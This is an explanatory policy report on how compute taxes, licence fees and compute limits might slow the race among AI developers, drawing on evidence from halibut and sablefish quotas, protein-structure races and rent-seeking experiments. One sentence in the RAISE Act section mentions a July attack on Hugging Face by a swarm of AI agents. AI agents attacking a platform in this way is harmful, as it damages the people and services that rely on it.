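A tax paid in stock has almost no effect on racing because the government takes a share of the costs as well as the winnings. Suppose it takes a fifth of each company in the benchmark contest. The original owners receive four fifths of any further winnings and, in effect, bear four fifths of the cost of further compute, so their best choice is still 18.75 units. Their profit falls from $1.25 billion to $1 billion, which is still enough to keep them in the race. The tax would affect racing more if founders cared about control,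 or if investors expected the government to repeat it.

Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first tax in the United States tied directly to the electricity that data centres use. Such a tax has only a weak effect on compute. If electricity made up a tenth of the cost of a unit of compute and the tax raised the price of electricity by a tenth, the unit would cost 1% more and total compute would fall by about 1%. Data centres can also serve developers anywhere, so a single state's tax may mostly change where they are located.

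### Slowing AI while raising money

Today's supporters of a compute tax want both to slow AI's rise and to protect the tax base as wages shrink, according to *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposes the tax. ITIF traces the idea to a robot tax that Bill Gates proposed in 2017 to replace revenue lost when machines displace workers.

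The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* argues that slowing AI and raising revenue are conflicting aims, because a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI leaves less to tax, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. In the benchmark contest, however, a higher compute tax both cuts compute and raises more money.

This depends on developers competing for a fixed prize. It would fail if they cared mainly about the absolute quality of their models, or if the tax sent training abroad, which National Law Review gives as a main objection to a tax on computing operations. The Tax Policy Center adds that the tax base shrinks as training grows more efficient, so better algorithms would reduce the revenue from a charge per operation as well as weaken its effect.

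Compute has a definite unit, unlike some other tax bases, such as tokens. Irwin and colleagues note that the number of tokens in a text depends on its language and on how the model splits up words, so they propose separate rates for different families of models. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* quotes a sceptic who doubts that anyone can say what one token is. Counting operations is simpler in principle, but the government still has to check the count in data centres around the world.

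### Limits on compute and the outlook for new charges

The RAISE Act 2.0 would address racing intensity without a charge. New York's AI office could limit the compute a developer uses for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could also ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including the deployment of a model in New York. StateScoop's account of the bill mentions no fee or tax on compute.

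The power to limit compute could do far more than any charge above. Like the compute cap described earlier, it would also make room for newcomers, and the bill would not cover them until they had spent $1 billion. A licence fee on all frontier developers could keep some newcomers out, but only if it were in the billions of dollars, far more than a share of an office's running costs.

The bill also requires state-licensed examiners to assess each covered company's safety practices. As in the FRONTIER Act, the examiners hold the licence, rather than the developers. If developers had to pay the examiners, the requirement would add to developers' fixed costs, as the Illinois audit does. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that outside researchers had only limited access and a few days to investigate the July attack by a swarm of AI agents on Hugging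 Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Longer and more thorough examinations would cost more, but probably still very little next to a leading developer's compute bill.

Congress may find it easier to pass a tax than a licensing rule. Faivre and Cen point out that major tax legislation can pass the Senate by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need enough votes to overcome a filibuster. A tax on training compute could use this route, but a licence requirement probably could not, because raising money would not be its main purpose. Crowell & Moring reported in late November that concern about AI had helped produce historic congressional majorities that promise federal action on it.

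## Evidence from fisheries, scientific races and laboratory contests

No government has yet charged AI developers enough to test these predictions, and New York's charge will probably be too small to do so. The evidence therefore has to come from other races, in which fishing boats compete for a limited catch, scientists compete to publish first, and volunteers compete for prizes in economics experiments.

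### A cap on the number of boats

Canada and the United States have long limited the total catch of Pacific halibut, a large and valuable flatfish. The authorities close the season once the fleet has landed that amount, so a boat that fishes slowly leaves more for its rivals. In 1979 Canada tried to control the resulting race in British Columbia by issuing only 435 boat licences. A cap on licences, like a licence fee, affects whether a boat enters the race.

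The table's figures come from *Controlling excess capacity in common-pool resource industries*, by Squires, Jeon and colleagues. The last column is the catch divided by the number of boats and the length of the season.

| Year | Active boats | Season (days) | Catch (million pounds) | Catch per boat per day of season (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 333 | 65 | 5.7 | 260 |
| 1985 | 363 | 22 | 9.6 | 1,200 |
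| 1988 | 435 | 14 | 12.9 | 2,110 |
| 1990 | 435 | 6 | 8.6 | 3,280 |
| 1991 | 433 | 214 | 7.2 | 80 |
| 1996 | 281 | 245 | 9.5 | 140 |

The cap was loose at first. Only about 300 boats were active when Canada introduced it, but people with little connection to the fishery won licences through protests and appeals. Over the next decade the owners of idle licences started to use them, and the number of active boats rose by about 30%.

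The new boats explain only a small part of the rush. If each boat had caught as much per day as in 1980, the 1990 fleet would have needed about 75 days to land its catch, but it took six. If the fleet had stayed at 333 boats fishing at the 1990 pace, the season would still have lasted only about eight days. More plentiful fish may explain some of the extra speed. The catch limit was 31% higher in 1990 than in 1980, but even if daily catches had risen in proportion, the season would have lasted about 58 days.

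The years from 1988 to 1990 show racing intensity most clearly, because the number of boats stayed at 435. Catch per boat per day rose by 55% in those two years.

Boats raced harder by adding whatever the rules did not restrict. Munro, Turris and colleagues (2009), in *Impacts of harvesting rights in Canadian Pacific fisheries*, list additions such as better hooks, power drums and automatic baiting machines. Boats also took on larger crews. The government restricted boat length and some kinds of gear, and kept shortening the season to protect the fish. Squires and colleagues argue that the shorter season gave each boat another reason to add equipment, since it had less time to catch its share.

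Economists welcomed licence caps in the 1970s because they expected competition between the licensed boats to be limited and easy to control. Munro and colleagues say they proved "spectacularly wrong". Boats fished in dangerous weather, and the whole catch reached the market at about the same time, which lowered its value. Owners could also sell their licences, so the licences tended to go to the most aggressive fishers. A licence fee could similarly select the developers willing to pay the most to race.

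The same thing happened in British Columbia's sablefish fishery, where Canada issued 48 licences in 1981. The number of active boats rose from 23 in 1983 to 47 in 1989, while the season fell from at least 95 days to 14 days per boat. At the earlier pace, twice as many boats would have needed about 53 days to land the slightly larger catch, so the increase in boats explains more of the drop than it did for halibut, but still only part of it.

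Alaska's halibut fishery offers a rough comparison. It had a catch limit but stayed open to new boats until 1995, according to Hartley and Fina in *Changes in Fleet Capacity Following the Introduction of Individual Vessel Quotas*. By the late 1980s, thousands of boats were racing there in seasons of two or three days. The fishery with a cap on boats and the one without both had seasons of a few days, although their fleets differed greatly in size.

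The Canadian evidence shows that a fixed number of competitors can race harder every year. It doesn't test the prediction that developers buy more compute after a rival leaves, because the cap never removed boats that were already fishing. Rules on boat length led owners to spend on crew and equipment instead, and a tax on compute could likewise lead developers to compete harder for researchers, data and better algorithms.

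The cap's failure would apply more directly to the AI race if it had hundreds of similar competitors. With only two or three developers, each might notice the others slowing down and do the same, which is much harder among 435 boats.

### Dividing up the catch

In 1991 Canada gave each licensed halibut boat a quota, a fixed share of the total catch, so a boat that fished faster no longer reduced its rivals' catch. The season lasted 214 days that year, compared with six the year before.

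The race ended before the number of boats fell much. For the first two years, owners could transfer quota only together with the licence, and the number of active boats hardly changed, from 435 in 1990 to 431 in 1992. In 1993 the government let owners lease quota to one another, and by 1996 the number of boats had fallen to 281.

In *The Effect of Introducing Individual Harvest Quotas Upon Fleet Capacity*, Munro concludes that quotas reduce the size of a fleet only if owners can trade them. The sablefish fishery supports this. Owners there could lease quota as soon as the system began in 1990, and the number of active boats fell from 47 to 30 in the first year.

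A licence fee leaves the reward for speed in place, and a compute tax makes speed more expensive without removing that reward, so neither works like a quota. The closest equivalents to a quota for AI are the proposals Tan and Gan discuss to share the prize or publish research findings. A limit on each developer's compute would be only a partial equivalent, since it would restrict what developers put into the race but not fix what each one wins.

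The slower fishery was also more profitable. Butler's *Fishing for a pension or peanuts?* reports two 1995 studies, one by Keith Casey and colleagues, which found that 94% of the catch reached the market fresh under the quotas. Before the quotas, processors had frozen most of the catch. The price fishers received reportedly rose by 55% in two years.

Newcomers then had to buy or lease quota from its owners. Canada had given the quota away in 1991, and by 2004 it was selling for as much as C$35 a pound. People's willingness to pay this much to join the slower fishery fits the earlier prediction that a compute tax can attract new developers by making the race calmer, although higher fish prices also raised the value of quota. The fishery stayed slow only because nobody could fish without quota.

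The original owners received most of this value. In Butler's averaged example from 2002, a boat sold its halibut for C$3.83 a pound, paid C$2.35 to lease the quota and C$0.28 in management fees, and kept C$1.20 for the skipper, crew and expenses. Crew employment fell by 32% in the first two years of the system. A licence fee would also raise the profits of the developers that remained, but the government would collect part of the gain.

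Quotas also need enforcement. Inspectors count the halibut at the dock, and fishers pay for the count. Munro and colleagues cite an abalone fishery in British Columbia where the government could not enforce the quotas, and the race resumed. Training compute is probably harder to measure than fish at a dock.

Even a limit on total harm may be exceeded during a race. Halibut catches exceeded the limit every year from 1985 to 1990, by 6% in 1990. The province's trawl boats landed more than twice the limit for Pacific ocean perch in 1987, and the government closed the trawl fishery for five months in 1995. A government that capped the industry's total training compute could have the same trouble if each developer gained by using its share of the cap early.

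### Thirty-nine fisheries and the weather

British Columbia's quotas might have worked for local reasons. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, studied such quotas across the United States, where they are often called catch shares. They compared 39 fisheries that adopted catch shares with similar fisheries that did not adopt them at the same time, and measured how the spread of the catch over the year changed in each. Birkenbach writes in *New evidence that catch shares slow the “race to fish”* that boats with catch shares took about a month longer on average to land 80% of the catch.

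Comparing similar fisheries helps separate the effect of the quotas from changes in fish prices or fuel costs that affected both. It cannot rule out that fisheries adopted quotas because their races had become unbearable, in which case they might have slowed down some other way even without them. The average effect is much smaller than the jump from six days to 214 in British Columbia, partly because some of the American fisheries already had long seasons.

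In a few of the 39 fisheries, boats caught their fish faster after the change. Most of these fisheries were for cheaper species, in places where boats held quota for several kinds of fish. The researchers think fishers hurried through the cheap species to leave more time for the valuable ones. A rule that slows one part of an AI race could similarly speed up another. If it covered only the largest training runs, for example, developers might rush through smaller models to free up time and staff.

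In *Slowing the race to fish*, the same three researchers say that a limit on the industry's total catch does not remove the incentive to race and can make racing worse. The halibut fishery had such a limit, along with the cap on licences, when its season shrank to six days.

Fishing also gives unusually direct evidence about how much safety people choose, because a boat's owner can decide to stay in port during a storm. Lisa Pfeiffer and Trevor Gratz studied this in the US West Coast sablefish fishery in *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety*. According to the public broadcaster KQED, the fishery had ordinary licences and a nine-day season in 1994, and individual quotas and a seven-month season by 2001. Pfeiffer combined fishing records with weather data to see how often boats went out on days with high winds.

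The rate of fishing on those days fell by 79%. NOAA Fisheries, the US government's fisheries agency, reports that the rate of safety incidents recorded by the Coast Guard in this fishery fell by 87%. Better boats or rescue services may also have reduced incidents, but the weather figures directly measure decisions about when to fish. *A Safer Catch?* uses data on fishers from around the United States and finds that quotas generally reduced fishing in bad weather, though the size of the reduction varied.

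These fishers were risking their own lives. An AI developer whose failure would also harm others takes into account only part of the danger it creates, so racing could push it to take even more risk than a fishing boat. Slowing down might improve safety less in AI than in fishing, though, because a boat that waits will usually get calmer weather, while waiting makes AI systems safer only if somebody uses the time to improve their safety.

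### Racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, often by scattering X-rays off protein crystals. Several teams may work on the same protein, and the first to publish gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) ask whether this competition makes the work worse.

Hill and Stein's model includes both decisions that matter for AI policy. A scientist first decides how much to invest in starting a project, and a larger investment makes the project more likely to get under way. The scientist then chooses how long to work on it. The value of the finished project is P·Q(m), where P is its scientific potential and Q(m) is its quality after m months of work.

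A simplified version shows why rivals make scientists hurry. Suppose a rival publishes first with probability λ in each month, and a team that loses gets nothing. The expected reward is then proportional to

P·Q(m)·e^(−λm),

and the best time to stop is when

Q′(m)/Q(m) = λ.

The left side is the percentage gain in quality from another month, and the right side is the risk of losing the race during that month. P has dropped out of the condition, so a project's importance makes scientists rush only indirectly. A more important project attracts more scientists, which raises λ and makes all of them stop sooner.

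For example, suppose a project reaches 63% of its best possible quality after one year and 86% after two. If the chance of losing the race is 2% a month, a scientist works for about 20 months and reaches 81% of the best possible quality. If more rivals enter and the chance rises to 5% a month, the scientist stops after about 12 months, at 63%.

The data come from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures that dates from 1971 and includes objective measures of each structure's quality. Clancy, who writes the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, points out that this lets Hill and Stein measure both effort and quality unusually well. Hill and Stein find that proteins with more scientific potential at the outset attract more competition, and that teams finish their structures faster and at lower quality.

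The important proteins might be harder to study, which would lower quality even without a race. To check this, Hill and Stein look at scientists whose jobs give them less reason to care about publishing first. If difficulty explained the whole decline, these scientists' work should get worse on important proteins by about as much as everyone else's. It gets worse by less, which suggests that the race causes part of the decline. The comparison is imperfect because these scientists may also differ in funding, equipment or the projects they choose.

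Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures would have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Even the lower figure is large for a field in which losing a race does fairly little harm to the losers. In a separate paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) find that teams beaten to a result are only 2.6% less likely to publish it. They also lose some of the attention, but these contests are far from winner-take-all. If the winner of an AI race kept much more of the prize, the pressure to cut corners would probably be stronger.

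In this case, nobody restricted entry or the time teams spent on each project. Projects with higher potential drew in more teams, which then spent less time on each one. The model implies that a licence fee which kept some teams out would lead the others to take more care. This matches Gan's race and Lee and Wilde's, but differs from the benchmark contest, in which each remaining developer buys more compute.

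The data support this point less firmly than the model does, because more important proteins also have more rivals. We therefore cannot tell what would happen if a government removed one laboratory and left the prize unchanged. Looking at scientists who cared less about being first comes closer to testing the effect of a lower reward for speed, and they rushed less on the important proteins.

Scientific quality is a reasonable stand-in for chosen safety, since both improve when people take more time. But a poor protein structure can be improved later and mainly burdens whoever redoes the work. An AI catastrophe could not be undone and would also harm the racing developers, and that harm gives them some reason for care that structural biologists lack.

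### Contests in the laboratory

Laboratory contests are less realistic than fisheries or scientific races, but an experimenter can set the prize, the number of contestants and the entry fee, and then compare what people do with what the theory predicts.

Anderson and Stafford (2003), in *An Experimental Analysis of Rent Seeking under Varying Competitive Conditions*, tested a 1995 model by the economist Mark Gradstein. Rent seeking is spending to win a prize that someone else has created, such as a government contract. The experiment varied the number of contestants, gave some higher costs than others, and added an entry fee.

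The fee reduced both the number of participants and the amount they spent, as the model predicts. Spending also rose with the number of competitors. In the benchmark contest, each new entrant raises total spending but lowers spending per contestant, so we cannot infer from this result whether those who remain after a fee race harder than before.

Overall, far fewer people took part than the model predicts. The same happened in another experiment, where people chose between a contest and a fixed payment for staying out. Spending moved towards the predicted level over time, but entry remained too low, and those who chose the contest earned about 10% more than those who took the payment. Perhaps people dislike the risk of losing, or expect the others to overspend.

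Overspending is common in such contests. Anderson and Freeborn, in *Varying the Intensity of Competition in a Multiple Prize Rent Seeking Experiment*, tested five levels of competition. At the most competitive level, a person's chance of winning equalled her share of total spending, as in the benchmark contest. At the lower levels, her own spending mattered more and other people's mattered less. People spent significantly more than predicted at every level.

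Suppose that, with the prize and costs unchanged, developers in the benchmark contest buy 25% more compute than the formula predicts, and everyone expects this before deciding whether to enter. Four developers would each earn a gross profit of only $1.6 billion, so the fourth would stay out. Three would each earn $5.6 billion and buy 27.8 units, or 83 in total. Overspending therefore leaves fewer developers and more compute than the standard prediction of four developers and 75 units.

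When the three developers overspend by 25%, they have little profit left after their fixed costs, so a $1 billion licence fee would drive one of them out and cut total compute from 83 units to 62.5. The same fee changes nothing in the benchmark. If developers kept overspending by 25% whatever the price of compute, a compute tax of $0.5 billion a unit would cut total compute by a third, as it does in the benchmark.

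People seem to have been harder to drive out in one experiment with three potential contestants. The entry fee that raised the most money was 40, while theory put the best fee at 11. One explanation is that people kept paying to enter at fees that should have deterred them. If so, a government that relied on the formula would set its fee too low to remove anyone.

A tax may also raise costs for some developers and not others. In theory, contestants generally spend less when their costs differ, because a high-cost rival is less of a threat. Anderson and Stafford found no support for this prediction. A government that exempted some developers from a compute tax therefore could not count on the resulting cost differences to reduce spending in the race.

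These experiments are better evidence about a fee than about a tax, because they charged an entry fee, and giving a few people higher costs is not the same as raising the cost of effort for everyone, as a tax would. They also leave out the features that make AI developers hard to deter. A developer that stays out of an AI race still faces the danger its rivals create, which is not true of someone who stays out of a laboratory contest. Laboratory contestants also have no data centres to abandon and don't believe that they are the safest ones to win. Low entry in the laboratory therefore probably overstates how many leading developers a fee would keep out. It may be a better guide to newcomers, who have less to abandon.
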